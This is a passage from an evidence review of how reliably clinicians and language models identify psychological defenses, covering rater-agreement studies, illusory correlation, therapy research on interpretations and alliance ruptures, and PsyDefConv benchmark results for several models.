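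Some teams settle their differences by discussion. In *Defense Mechanism Functioning in Patients With Breast Cancer*, two raters evaluated interviews independently and then reached a consensus. Discussion may well improve the final rating, but the consensus doesn't show how often the raters initially disagreed.

Raters also agree more when their judgments stay close to the words spoken. Palmieri, Cimmino Picone and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limits of Psychodynamic Intervention Rating Scale (PIRS)*, reviewed studies that used a system for sorting therapists' statements into categories such as questions, reflections and interpretations. They cite reliability of 91% to 93% for sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy and 98% to 100% for psychodynamic and psychoanalytic sessions. These percentages are not directly comparable with kappas, but it makes sense that agreement would be higher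 here than for individual defenses. A rater can usually see in a transcript that a therapist offered an interpretation, but has to judge what a patient was leaving out to decide that the patient was rationalizing.

Coarser claims and claims closer to the patient's words leave out most of what makes an interpretation interesting. For example, "Some of what you said in this interview falls at the disavowal level" leaves out what the patient is disavowing and why. "You are rationalizing because you are afraid of failing" is more specific, but it combines a named defense, on which trained raters agree only moderately, with a free-form motive of the kind on which Seitz's group mostly failed to agree. The high DMRS coefficients therefore do not support the statement about fear.

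### Raters who agree and are wrong

Poor agreement limits how accurate raters can be. If two raters choose from a list with one correct answer and agree in 44% of cases, their average accuracy cannot exceed 72%, because at most one of them can be right in the other 56%. Good agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since two raters can agree every time and always be wrong.

In the 1960s, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman found that large numbers of clinicians shared false beliefs about the Draw-a-Person test, in which clinicians infer personality traits from a person's drawings of people. According to *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015), 91% of the clinical psychologists the Chapmans surveyed said that unusual eyes tend to indicate suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasized head indicates intelligence. Many earlier studies had looked for such connections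 and failed to find them.

The Chapmans then gave undergraduates a set of drawings, each with two statements about the man who had supposedly drawn it. The pairings were random, so there was no connection to find. The students still reported the same connections as the clinicians, including one between unusual eyes and suspiciousness. Most people already associate eyes with watchfulness, and the students apparently saw what they expected to see. The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation.

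They got the same result in 1969 with the Rorschach inkblot test. Clinicians named certain responses, such as seeing feminine clothing in a blot, as signs of homosexuality, which psychiatrists then classified as a disorder. Students who studied responses with no statistical relation to homosexuality reported the same signs.

Training did not protect people from the effect in a later study by Dowling and Graham (1976), which used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire with scales for traits such as depression. The researchers paired the names of the scales with ten statements about behavior so that no statement appeared more often with one scale than with another. Undergraduates reported a connection for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine. The graduate students had probably learned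 more about what each scale was supposed to mean, so they expected more connections. Watts and colleagues take this as a sign that experience doesn't necessarily help, though taking a course is different from practicing for years.

All of these experiments used artificial materials, and clinicians with real patients might eventually notice that a sign doesn't work. However, they would need to compare how often it occurs in patients with and without the motive it is supposed to reveal. Suppose a clinician has seen 90 patients who turned down promotions. Forty of the 60 who were afraid of failing complained about the hours, as did 20 of the 30 who were not afraid. Two-thirds of each group complained, so the complaint is no evidence of fear. But the clinician can remember 40 patients who had both the fear and the complaint, and Watts and colleagues cite research showing that people judge such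 connections mainly from the cases in which both things occur. The clinician will therefore feel well supported by experience, as Adler did.

Raters can agree on scores that don't measure what they are meant to measure, so researchers have to test validity separately. In *Inter-rater Reliability and Construct Validity of the Lerner Defense Scale*, Rosso, Airaldi and Camoirano (2021) tested both agreement and validity for a scale that scores defenses from Rorschach responses. They found substantial agreement between raters. They also checked whether the scores could separate 40 patients with more severe personality problems from 40 with milder ones and from 80 people who were not patients.

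### What defense ratings predict

The DMRS has some evidence of validity of this kind. According to *Defense Mechanism Functioning in Patients With Breast Cancer*, people who use less adaptive defenses tend to have more anxiety and psychological impairment. *Efficacy of an adjunctive brief psychodynamic psychotherapy to usual inpatient treatment*, the plan for a trial with depressed inpatients, says overall defensive functioning can detect change over time and predict improvement in major depression, but doesn't give a figure for how strong the prediction is. Di Giuseppe and Perry make the stronger claim that more than half a century of research has demonstrated the effect of defensive functioning on well-being and on treatment. Perry developed the scales, so he is not neutral, but a measure that picked up nothing real would be unlikely to correlate with anxiety and recovery.

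These findings are averages, and they allow for many exceptions. Suppose that overall defensive functioning and symptoms correlate at −0.4, so that people with more adaptive defenses tend to have fewer symptoms. If both measures follow a normal distribution and we pick two people at random, the one with the less adaptive defenses will have more symptoms about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even a correlation of −0.6 would raise the figure only to about 70%.

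A claim about one sentence is riskier still, because the research supports scores based on whole interviews. A single remark contributes little to such a score, and people use defenses from several levels in one conversation. *Defense Mechanisms and Treatment Response in Depressed Inpatients* describes an extra level for psychotic defenses, such as delusional projection, which researchers validated with 80 patients who had depression, bipolar disorder, personality disorders or schizophrenia. They found these defenses in people whose overall functioning varied widely. So even an extreme defense in a transcript doesn't establish how well the person functions overall, and an ordinary one like rationalization is much weaker evidence.

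Predicting an outcome is also different from explaining a remark. A patient's average score might correctly predict a slow recovery from depression even if raters had mislabeled many of the sentences that went into it, provided their errors roughly canceled out. But when a therapist interprets one of those sentences to the patient, averaging can't offset a mistake.

### Errors that lean in one direction

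Errors cancel out only if they are random, and some of the best-known errors in clinical judgment are systematic. In *A Patient by Any Other Name*, Langer and Abelson (1974) showed clinicians a videotaped interview with a man who had recently applied for a new job. Some were behavior therapists, who focus on what people do, and others had a psychoanalytic background. The researchers told half of each group beforehand that the man was a job applicant, and the other half that he was a patient.

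The clinicians all watched the same tape of a man. Some were told he was a job applicant and others that he was a patient. The behavior therapists described him as fairly well adjusted under either label, but the analytic clinicians thought him significantly more disturbed if they believed he was a patient. Those who had heard "job applicant" used phrases like "candid and innovative" and "ordinary, straightforward". Those who had heard "patient" called him a "tight, defensive person" and "frightened of his own aggressive impulses", and one wrote of hostility that was "repressed or channeled".

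The label gave the analytic clinicians some real information. People who seek treatment are more likely to be troubled than people who apply for jobs, so a careful clinician should start from a higher base rate for patients. But these clinicians also described fear and hidden hostility as though they had observed them in this man, when much of the difference between the patient and job-applicant descriptions came from the label. The experiment used only one interviewee, and it doesn't show that the behavior therapists judged him correctly, since their judgments could have been consistent but wrong.

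More time with a person may not correct such an error. Langer and Abelson cite a study of simulated job interviews in which researchers led interviewers to expect someone warm or cold. The expectation affected the interviewers' ratings, but the length of the conversation, which was 10, 20 or 30 minutes, made no significant difference.

Darley and Gross (1983) use the term "cognitive confirmation effect" for cases like the videotape experiment, in which observers find what they expect without interacting with the person. Grünbaum objected to evidence from analysis on the grounds that analysts influence what patients say. The clinicians who watched the tape could not influence the man, yet the label still changed what many of them saw. Preventing analysts from suggesting answers to patients therefore removes only one source of error.

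A therapist's reading of a patient's defenses may also vary with the strength of their alliance. Junod, de Roten and colleagues (2005), in *How to address patients' defences*, studied seven patients with a strong therapeutic alliance and eight with a weak one. For each patient, they compared the level of defense the patient used most with the level the therapist most often addressed when interpreting defenses. Therapists in strong alliances tended to address the patient's main level or a more mature one, while those in weak alliances tended to address a less mature level.

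Junod and colleagues' pilot study had only 15 patients, so it can't establish how common the pattern is. It also can't show the cause, since therapists may think less of patients they are struggling with, or patients may withdraw from therapists who underestimate them. The measure of accuracy is rough, because a therapist who comments on a rare but real defense counts as inaccurate if that defense is not at the patient's usual level. Still, if the pattern holds, therapists are most likely to give an unflattering interpretation when the relationship is already going badly. A patient who objects may be right, and a therapist who takes the objection as more immaturity will make things worse.

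Knowing a patient well can cause a different error. Palmieri and colleagues describe a study by Bhatia and colleagues of 19 patients in short-term therapy, which found that therapists mainly interpreted each patient's most prominent defenses. When a patient used an uncharacteristic defense, therapists could go on addressing the usual ones. A patient's history is normally good evidence, but a therapist who relies on it too much may not notice when the patient does something new.

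The same review describes a study of 29 patients by Stigler and colleagues, who measured accuracy by comparing each patient's CCRT with the theme implied by the therapist's interpretations. Therapists were less accurate with patients whose defenses were more adaptive, perhaps because these patients have less rigid patterns for a therapist to recognize. The sample was small and all the patients had sought treatment, but the result gives no reason to expect more accurate interpretations of people who are coping well and never asked for one.

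## What interpretations do to patients in psychotherapy studies

Researchers can rarely establish whether a therapist's interpretation is true, but they can track how patients fare after hearing it. If accurate interpretations help and inaccurate or frequent ones harm, patients' outcomes should differ. There is some evidence that interpretations help when they fit the patient. It is harder to draw conclusions from the evidence about harm, and most of the studies are small.

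### Interpretations that fit the patient

Luborsky and Crits-Christoph's *Understanding Transference* (1998) reprints their 1988 study with Andrew Cooper, which followed 43 patients in psychodynamic therapy that lasted about a year on average. Trained judges identified each patient's central relationship theme (CCRT) from at least ten stories told in early sessions. Judges also rated how closely the therapist's interpretations in two early sessions matched that theme. If a patient wanted support and expected others to turn away, an interpretation that mentioned both would score high for accuracy, and one about rivalry with a brother would score low.

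Patients whose therapists were more accurate about the wish and the expected response tended to improve more. This held after the researchers accounted for errors in the therapist's technique and the strength of the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between therapist and patient and their agreement on goals and tasks. Accuracy about the patient's own reaction, such as withdrawing, did not predict improvement. The researchers suggest that patients may already be more aware of how they react than of what they want and expect.

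Luborsky and Crits-Christoph describe "accuracy" in these studies as shorthand for a match with the core conflictual relationship theme (CCRT), and they doubt that an external standard of truth is possible. A therapist can score well by listening closely to a patient's stories and keeping interpretations close to them. That takes skill, but a high score doesn't establish that the patient has the motive the therapist describes.

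The correlation may have other explanations. Patients who are already doing well may describe their relationships more clearly, which makes accurate interpretations easier. Healthier patients, or patients with simpler patterns, may be easier to read and quicker to recover. The researchers measured accuracy early in treatment, which makes the first explanation less likely but doesn't rule out the others. Patients who heard less accurate interpretations improved less on average, but that doesn't mean they got worse.

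George Silberschatz and colleagues (1986) rated how well each interpretation fitted the patient's plan formulation and looked at what the patient did immediately afterward. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues report the results for the three patients, who all had depression or a milder chronic form of it. When an interpretation fitted the plan better, the patient tended to engage more deeply with their feelings. The correlation was 0.54 for the patient who eventually did very well, 0.28 for the one who did moderately well, and 0.25 for the one who did poorly. For the last two, fit explains less than a tenth of the variation in how the patient responded.

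A later study of seven patients found that fit with the plan correlated highly with outcome, both at the end of therapy and six months later. With so few patients, one or two unusual cases could produce or hide such a correlation.

If accurate interpretations work by giving patients insight, patients who gain more insight should improve more. Luborsky and Crits-Christoph tested this with the same 43 patients by rating how well each understood their own CCRT in the third and fifth sessions. Gains in understanding did not predict outcome. This is weak evidence against the theory, because two sessions is a very short time to gain insight and average understanding hardly changed between them.

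### Interpretations about the therapist

Much of the research on how often therapists should offer interpretations is about transference interpretations, which explain something about the patient's relationship with the therapist. *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy* (Høglend, Bøgwald and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a patient who complains that a colleague does less than her share of the work, and who has had a headache since the last session. In an ordinary interpretation, the therapist links the headache to the difficulty of confronting the colleague. In a transference interpretation, the therapist suggests that the patient may also feel that the therapist isn't doing enough, and finds that hard to say.

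Schut (2005) describes early research in which patients in short-term therapy did better when their therapists made more interpretations, including ones that linked the therapist to a parent. But Høglend (2014), in *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy*, considers the early findings on these parent links tentative at best because the researchers calculated so many correlations.

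Later studies, however, linked transference interpretations to worse outcomes. William Piper and colleagues (1991) studied 64 patients in short-term psychodynamic therapy with eight therapists. Among patients with a history of mature relationships, those who received a higher proportion of transference interpretations tended to have a weaker alliance with their therapist and a worse outcome. Høglend counts eight studies, including Piper's, in which more frequent transference interventions were associated with worse outcomes. Some researchers concluded that these interventions were ineffective or harmful.

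That conclusion assumes that therapists interpret equally often with all kinds of patients, but Høglend cites several studies in which therapists made more transference interventions when patients were difficult or sessions had turned hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of 50 difficult patients and 70% of 50 easier patients improve, whatever the therapist says. Therapists make many transference interpretations to 40 of the difficult patients and 10 of the easier ones. Of the 50 patients who hear many, 19 improve (38%), compared with 31 of the 50 who hear few (62%), so the interpretations look harmful although they have no effect.

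Researchers can get around this problem by deciding how often the therapist interprets. In an early experiment by Høglend's group with 43 patients, one form of therapy averaged six transference interventions per session and the other averaged one. Patients who received fewer did better. Høglend and colleagues call the design quasi-experimental, so the result is less secure than one from a fully randomized trial. It is still better evidence that six interventions per session is too many than the correlations are.

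Anxiety is a possible reason. *When Is Transference Work Useful in Dynamic Psychotherapy?*, an editorial that accompanied the 2006 trial, describes the view that too much attention to the relationship with the therapist may make patients "inordinately anxious", especially in brief therapy. Joyce and Piper (1993) concluded that transference interpretation strongly influences therapy and can be effective if therapists use it judiciously and in line with a careful formulation of the patient's difficulty.

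### The Norwegian trial

In the 2006 trial, Høglend and colleagues randomly assigned 100 patients to two versions of the same therapy. The patients had sought help for depression, anxiety, personality disorders or problems with other people. Therapists made one to three transference interpretations per session with 52 of the patients. With the other 48, they avoided transference interpretations and interpreted the patient's relationships outside therapy instead. Both groups had weekly 45-minute sessions for a year.

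The same seven therapists treated both groups, after training for up to four years to deliver both versions of the therapy equally well. Patients didn't know which technique the researchers were studying. Clinicians who didn't know which group each patient was in listened to recordings of 447 sessions and confirmed that the therapists had kept the two versions distinct.

Both groups improved a great deal and did not differ significantly on any of four outcome measures. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference, so it could easily have missed a small one.

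Before treatment, the researchers had also rated each patient's lifelong pattern of relationships on a scale from primitive to mature, which psychodynamic therapists call the quality of object relations. Like most clinicians, they expected transference interpretations to work best for patients with mature relationships. But among the 44 patients with poorer relationships, those who received transference interpretations did better on the main clinician-rated scale by about half a standard deviation, so the average patient who received them did better than roughly 70% of those who did not. Among the 55 patients with more mature relationships, the differences were small and slightly favored therapy without transference interpretations.

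This finding is less secure than the lack of an overall difference. The difference among the 44 patients was statistically significant only by a looser standard, which the researchers had chosen in advance for subgroups. The quality of patients' relationships significantly changed the effect on only two measures, both rated by clinicians rather than reported by patients. *Therapeutic Atmosphere in Psychotherapy Sessions*, a later paper on the same trial, divides the patients into still smaller groups and reports a large benefit for women with poorer relationships and a slight negative effect for men with better ones.

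The trial shows that a moderate number of transference interpretations doesn't noticeably harm patients on average, at least when experienced therapists make them. The patients who seemed least suited to such interpretations may even gain the most from them, and a therapist who had read only the earlier studies might have withheld them from those patients. But the trial doesn't refute Piper's result, because Høglend's therapists never made transference interpretations at a high rate, and the small differences among patients with mature relationships were in the direction Piper had found.

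The trial also can't show that interpretation is better or worse than no interpretation, because therapists interpreted in both groups. The special techniques in the transference group also included encouraging patients to explore their feelings about the therapy and to say what they thought the therapist felt about them. Some of the benefit may have come from this encouragement.

Høglend describes a follow-up in which the advantage for patients with poorer relationships lasted three years after treatment. Gains in insight during therapy statistically accounted for this advantage. That finding supports the traditional theory better than the two-session comparison by Luborsky and Crits-Christoph did, but Høglend warns that an unknown factor correlated with insight could be the real cause.

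In a second Norwegian trial, *The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)*, Ulberg, Hummelen and colleagues (2021) tested the technique on depressed patients aged 16 to 18. They randomly assigned the patients to 28 weeks of psychoanalytic therapy with or without exploration of the relationship with the therapist. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, a clinician-rated scale of relationships, insight and coping. Depression scores, however, fell faster in the group with transference work from the twelfth week to a year after treatment.

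That result supports the technique only moderately. Depression was a secondary outcome, and the researchers chose the twelfth week as the dividing point after looking at plots of the data. They also analyzed only 69 patients, although they had calculated that they needed 100 to detect a moderate difference reliably.

### Results in both directions

Zilcha-Mano and colleagues collected 18 studies of interpretation, with 1,011 patients. The studies were too varied to combine statistically, so the reviewers scored each result as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives their scores for the six studies that measured what happened within the session.

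| Patients or sessions | What the researchers measured | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 women in 12-session therapy | Helpfulness, reactions, emotional experience | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 patients with severe grief reactions | Whether patients went on to express feelings, meaning or bare facts | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 patients with depression (Silberschatz) | Depth of engagement with feelings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
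| 32 patients in a first session | Maturity of defenses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 sessions with trainee therapists | Collaboration and insight | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 24 patients in their first three sessions | Alliance | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The total is ten positive, six neutral and four negative scores, but nine of the positive scores come from two studies with a combined 28 patients, and all four negative scores come from one study of 24 patients. The direction of the result also depends on what researchers measured, so the same interpretation could score well on one measure and badly on another. Interpretations often led patients to talk more about their feelings, but they were associated with a worse therapeutic alliance in the only one of the six studies that measured it.

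The study of trainee therapists compared interpretations with open questions that invited patients to think about what their feelings or behavior might mean. Patients gained about as much insight from the questions as from the interpretations. They also tended to become more collaborative after a question than after an interpretation, although this difference just missed statistical significance. If the result holds up in larger samples, a therapist can often get the benefit of an interpretation without asserting anything about the patient's motives.

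Zilcha-Mano and colleagues found that interpretations had both positive and neutral effects on outcomes at the end of treatment, with some evidence that they can be harmful in particular situations.

*Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* (Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas, 2020) reviewed ten studies with 121 patients and also found mixed results. In a study of six patients in emotion-focused therapy for depression, therapists interpreted more in the cases that went badly. But the researchers grouped interpretation with challenges, self-disclosure and comments on the relationship between therapist and patient, so any of these could account for the result. In a study of psychoanalysis, therapists clarified, interpreted and addressed defenses more often with patients who did well. Those therapists were also warmer and more supportive, which could equally explain the better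 outcomes.

The clearest pattern in Kadur and colleagues' review is that supportive and exploratory statements were mostly associated with improvement, while controlling and challenging ones were associated with poor results. This difference in tone may explain some of the disagreement about interpretation, since "You are rationalizing" can be an invitation to reflect or an accusation, depending on who says it and how. The ten studies used twelve systems for classifying therapists' statements, and no two studies shared a system, so the same remark could count as an interpretation in one study and a challenge in another.

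### Ruptures in the alliance and their repair

A rupture is a strain or breakdown in the alliance. During a rupture, a patient may argue with the therapist or may become quiet and agreeable. Ruptures matter because patients with a stronger alliance tend to do better. Kadur and colleagues cite an analysis in which the alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes (a correlation of about 0.28).

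Interpreting patients' defenses seems to be risky for the alliance. Palmieri and colleagues describe a study of 36 patients in which therapists interpreted defenses more often, and more deeply, in sessions with a weak alliance. They did so mainly when patients used disavowal defenses such as denial and rationalization. The researchers couldn't tell whether the interpretations weakened the alliance or whether therapists interpreted more because it was already weak. Either way, therapists made claims about hidden motives when patients were least likely to welcome them. The pilot study by Junod and colleagues suggested that therapists may also underestimate their patients at those moments.

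What else a therapist says may matter as much as the interpretation itself. In a study of 20 patients, also in Palmieri and colleagues' review, the alliance stayed strong or improved when therapists mixed interpretations with reflections and support, and stayed weak when they made one interpretation after another. However, in a study of 12 patients, the alliance could also stay weak when therapists relied mostly on support. The patients there with a consistently strong alliance had therapists who interpreted more from the first session and adjusted what they said to how the patient was functioning.

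Therapists can sometimes repair a rupture by talking about it. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues give an example drawn from several real cases. A patient describing an upsetting event suddenly becomes distant. The therapist asks whether they did something to cause this, then wonders aloud whether it was looking at the clock just before. The patient hesitates, then says that it hurt. The therapist explains the glance, apologizes, and only then asks whether something similar happens in the patient's other relationships. The therapist's guess about a hidden feeling was based on an event they had both witnessed, and the patient could confirm or reject it.

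Høglend describes a treatment built on this approach, in which therapists watch for ruptures and acknowledge their own part in them. In a trial of 128 patients with anxious or avoidant types of personality disorder, it worked as well as two other therapies, and fewer patients dropped out. In a smaller trial, depression improved more when therapists added work on ruptures to cognitive therapy. In a pilot study, training therapists to strengthen the alliance led to only small, nonsignificant improvements in symptoms but larger improvements in quality of life.

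Accuracy may matter more than usual during a repair. In a study of 11 patients, Palmieri and colleagues report that therapists' interpretations fitted the core conflictual relationship theme (CCRT) about equally well in rupture, repair and ordinary sessions. But patients whose therapists were more accurate in the repair sessions had better outcomes.

Researchers disagree about whether therapists should make transference interpretations when the alliance is weak. A study of five patients with severe personality problems found that early interpretations could make a weak alliance worse. In the Norwegian trial, transference work helped most when patients had both poor relationships and a weak alliance. Høglend suggests that carefully discussing such a patient's relationship with the therapist may disprove the patient's expectation of being treated badly. The trial is much larger than the five-patient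 study, but its therapists had unusually long training, which may be why they could do transference work safely with these patients.

There is little direct evidence that badly timed interpretations harm patients. *Training implications of harmful effects*, a paper on how training might prevent harm in psychotherapy, describes premature interpretation as a concern based on clinical observation and theory. It advises therapist trainers to treat the guideline against premature interpretation as tentative until other kinds of evidence support it.

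### What carries over to a chat assistant

These researchers compared average accuracy, frequency or technique across sessions, and then looked at the alliance or at symptoms. None of them isolated the harm from a single wrong interpretation, by a therapist or by a machine. A developer therefore can't use the results to determine whether, or how much, it hurts a user to read "You are afraid of failing" when it is false.

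These benefits don't transfer easily to language models. Before treatment in the Norwegian trial, an independent clinician interviewed each patient for two hours, and several others listened to the recording. Therapists with 10 to 25 years of experience then saw each patient about 34 times. The patients had asked for therapy that explores motives and had given written consent. A user who wants a short note to her manager hasn't asked for her motives to be explored. Therapists can also discuss a doubtful interpretation with a supervisor and correct it in the next session, but an assistant may not have another conversation with the user.

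Without similar material, an assistant also can't be accurate in the sense that Luborsky and Crits-Christoph measured. Their judges needed at least ten stories about a patient's relationships to identify one theme, and the promotion message contains none. A user who has spent weeks describing conflicts with friends and colleagues may have typed enough for a comparable attempt, but the assistant's reading would still have to be checked against independent judges before anyone could call it accurate in this limited sense.

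The comparison between interpretations and open questions applies better to language models, because an assistant can ask a question without knowing the answer. If the user seems undecided about the promotion, the assistant can ask what is making the decision difficult. She can then mention the hours, the commute or a fear of failing, or say that she only wants the note.

The research on ruptures is also useful because an assistant, like a therapist, can admit that it assumed too much when a user objects. But the therapist in the example noticed the problem because the patient became distant mid-conversation. A user who feels misread may take the finished note and leave, just as a satisfied user would, so the assistant would have no sign that anything was wrong.

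## How accurately models label defenses in text

Researchers can ask a language model to read what someone said and name the level of defense, as a clinical rater would, and then count how often its label matches the one trained people chose. Na and colleagues built PsyDefConv, the first public collection of conversations for this purpose, and used it to test twelve models.

### The conversations and their labels

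PsyDefConv contains 200 English conversations in which one person types about a problem and another tries to support them. They come from an older collection written by crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. The most common problems are ongoing depression (58 conversations), a job crisis (49) and a breakup (42). The people seeking help wrote 2,336 of the 4,709 messages.

Two annotators, both co-authors with expertise in psychology and language processing, gave each of those 2,336 messages one of nine labels: a DMRS level, "No Defense" or "Needs More Information". They could read the conversation only up to the message they were labeling. They did not try to name individual defenses, because a short chat rarely shows how a person behaves across time and situations. The handbook's rules were not to count plain statements of feeling or factual criticism of someone else as defenses,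 and not to infer lasting traits without explicit support.

The annotators first practiced on four rounds of ten conversations and discussed their disagreements after each round. Cohen's kappa was 0.496 in the first round, fell to 0.426 in the second, after the protocol changed, and rose to 0.642 and 0.667 in the last two. On the full corpus it was 0.639. If both annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the final corpus, they would agree on 31% of messages by chance, so a kappa of 0.639 would mean they agreed on about 75%. They resolved their disagreements by discussion.

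| Label | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-adaptive (level 7) | 1,211 | 51.8% |
| Immature (levels 1 to 4) | 442 | 18.9% |
| Neurotic or obsessional (levels 5 and 6) | 277 | 11.9% |
| No Defense | 371 | 15.9% |
| Needs More Information | 35 | 1.5% |

These base rates depend on the topic. Annotators labeled about 26% of messages in conversations about breakups as showing immature defenses, compared with about 15% in conversations about academic pressure. Most messages showed healthy coping or no defense, even though their writers had come to talk about their troubles.

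### Accuracy and macro-F1

A program that always answered "high-adaptive" would be right on about 52% of the corpus. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure, and researchers rank models mainly by macro-F1 score.

F1 is calculated for one label at a time. It combines precision, the share of a model's uses of the label that are correct (the positive predictive value), with recall, the share of messages deserving the label that the model finds:

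F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose annotators mark 90 messages as high-adaptive and 10 as disavowal. One model labels all 100 as high-adaptive. Another correctly labels five of the disavowal messages but also labels five high-adaptive messages as disavowal. Both models label 90% of the messages correctly. The first has an F1 of 0.95 for high-adaptive and 0 for disavowal, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47. The second has F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.50, which give a macro-F1 of 0.72.

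The official PsyDefConv score is an average across eight labels, leaving out "No Defense". The table gives results on the 472 messages held back for testing. "Zero-shot" models received label definitions but no labeled examples, while fine-tuned models had further training on labeled messages.

| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "high-adaptive" | 51.5% | 0.085 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 52.8% | 0.195 |
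| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, zero-shot | 55.7% | 0.262 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 56.4% | 0.260 |
| Ministral-8B, fine-tuned | 64.8% | 0.315 |
| Winner of the 2026 competition | 70.1% | 0.420 |

GPT-5 labeled 249 of the 472 messages correctly, six more than a program that ignores their text. Its macro-F1 was also higher than the program's, so it could distinguish some of the levels, but not well. DeepSeek-V3.2 did much better when it reasoned before answering; without reasoning, its accuracy was only 39.8%. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-5, did better after being given examples of how the two annotators applied the labels.

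The PsyDefDetect competition ran from December 2025 to April 2026 and ranked 21 teams. According to *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026*, macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.063 to 0.420, and no system that relied mainly on zero-shot prompting scored above 0.30. The winning system, described in *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026), had nine fine-tuned models vote on each message. The team chose models that tended to make different mistakes, so that correct models could outvote mistaken ones. One of the models scored 0.307 alone, and five copies of it trained on different parts of the data scored 0.373 together.

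More recent general models did not do much better without special preparation. *UTS at PsyDefDetect* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026), which describes the second-place entry, also reports scores of 0.265 for GPT-5.4 and 0.261 for a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Models released since the competition may well do better, but they would face the same short messages and disputed labels.

If each annotator had won half of the disputes, each would have matched the final label on about 88% of messages, well above the winner's 70%. This human comparison is rough, and it favors the annotators because they produced the final labels.

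The results for single levels are more relevant to a remark like "You are rationalizing". The winning system used the disavowal label, which covers rationalization, 30 times and was right 8 times, or 27%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 10 of the 23 times it used the label. An assistant that named the specific defense in those messages would be right at most as often, and could easily do worse.

### Which way the errors lean

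Na and colleagues published a full count of which labels two of their models confused. Readers can use these counts to calculate how often each model gave an immature label (levels 1 to 4) to each kind of message.

| Annotators' label | Messages | Immature label from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immature label from Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Defense | 75 | 2 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| High-adaptive | 243 | 19 (8%) | 12 (5%) |
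| Neurotic or obsessional | 57 | 8 (14%) | 5 (9%) |
| Immature | 90 | 48 (53%) | 45 (50%) |
| Needs More Information | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Gemini gave an immature label to 21 (under 7%) of the 318 messages in which the annotators saw a healthy defense or none, and Ministral did so for 4%. Both models made the opposite error at a much higher rate. Of the 90 messages in which the annotators saw an immature defense, Gemini labeled 24 (27%) high-adaptive and Ministral labeled 26 (29%) high-adaptive.

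The best systems also mistake unhealthy defenses for healthy ones more often than the reverse. Steigerwald and colleagues' models labeled 7 of the 13 neurotic messages high-adaptive. When Galat and Rizoiu ran their main system three times on the training messages, 54% of the errors it made in all three runs were messages wrongly labeled "high-adaptive". These results are evidence against the idea that language models asked to classify messages see pathology everywhere.

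The models' immature labels were far from reliable. Of the 79 that Gemini gave, the annotators had also chosen an immature level in 48 cases (61%), and the same level in only 32 (41%). Gemini mislabeled only 7% of healthy and undefended messages as immature, but these messages were so common that they account for 21 of the 79 labels.

The lean toward healthy labels may come partly from the instructions. The handbook instructed annotators who could not separate two levels to choose the less mature one or "Needs More Information". The zero-shot prompt lacked this rule and instructed models to pick the level with the strongest evidence, or "No Defense" if the evidence was weak or contradictory. Gemini labeled 47 of the 243 high-adaptive messages "No Defense", more than twice as many as it labeled immature. In Galat and Rizoiu's test, GPT-5.4 also chose "No Defense" more often than the annotators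 did, for 30.5% of messages compared with about 16%. Training may also have pushed fine-tuned models toward "high-adaptive", since over half of their training examples carried that label.

The annotators may also have been too quick to find a defense. Galat and Rizoiu give an example from the training data in which someone answers "How are you today?" with "I'm OK. Just dealing with a lot of unknowns." The final label is obsessional, on the grounds that the person mentions a difficulty but shows none of the feeling that should go with it. A model that reads the reply as someone managing stress sensibly would be marked wrong. But people often answer a greeting briefly, especially in text to a stranger, and the missing emotion may just be good manners. The reply alone doesn't support the label, though the earlier conversation, which the annotators could see, may have.

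Galat and Rizoiu consider missing feeling or missing thought central to many defenses, and they included this idea in their system's instructions. They also instructed the system to choose a less mature level when the choice was unclear and to name a specific healthy defense before answering "high-adaptive". Together with lists of typical behaviors and commonly confused levels, these instructions raised macro-F1 from 0.268 to 0.382, but accuracy rose only from 65.3% to 66.3%.

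Favoring the less mature reading in doubtful cases is a sensible way to win a competition in which rare labels count as much as common ones, but it would be a bad way to tune a chat assistant. It would lead the assistant to tell more people that they are in denial when they aren't, and macro-F1 doesn't measure how that affects them. Steigerwald and colleagues worry about the opposite error, because a clinician who mistakes a neurotic defense for healthy coping may miss a patient who needs help. That concern makes sense in a clinic, where someone can follow up on a false alarm. Even so, they argue that assigning defense labels to a person's words is "itself a psychological intervention" that requires clinical supervision and informed consent.

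### Recognizing that the evidence is too thin

Models did badly on the "Needs More Information" label. Gemini 2.5 Pro never used it, and Ministral-8B used it 19 times but was right once. The winning system used it five times and found two of the seven messages that should have received it.

The test set has only seven such messages, so these figures are very imprecise. They also partly reflect the prompt. Annotators with weak evidence had instructions to consider "Needs More Information", whereas the models had instructions to fall back on "No Defense". A model that followed the prompt would therefore seldom abstain in the way the benchmark rewards. Falling back on "No Defense" avoids attributing a defense to the person, but it asserts that there is none when nobody can tell.

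The annotators labeled only 1.5% of messages "Needs More Information", even though they initially disagreed about roughly a quarter of all messages. Some of those disagreements will have been slips that a second look could correct, but short chat messages are unlikely to support a definite answer 98.5% of the time. A model trained on these labels learns to abstain as rarely as the annotators did.

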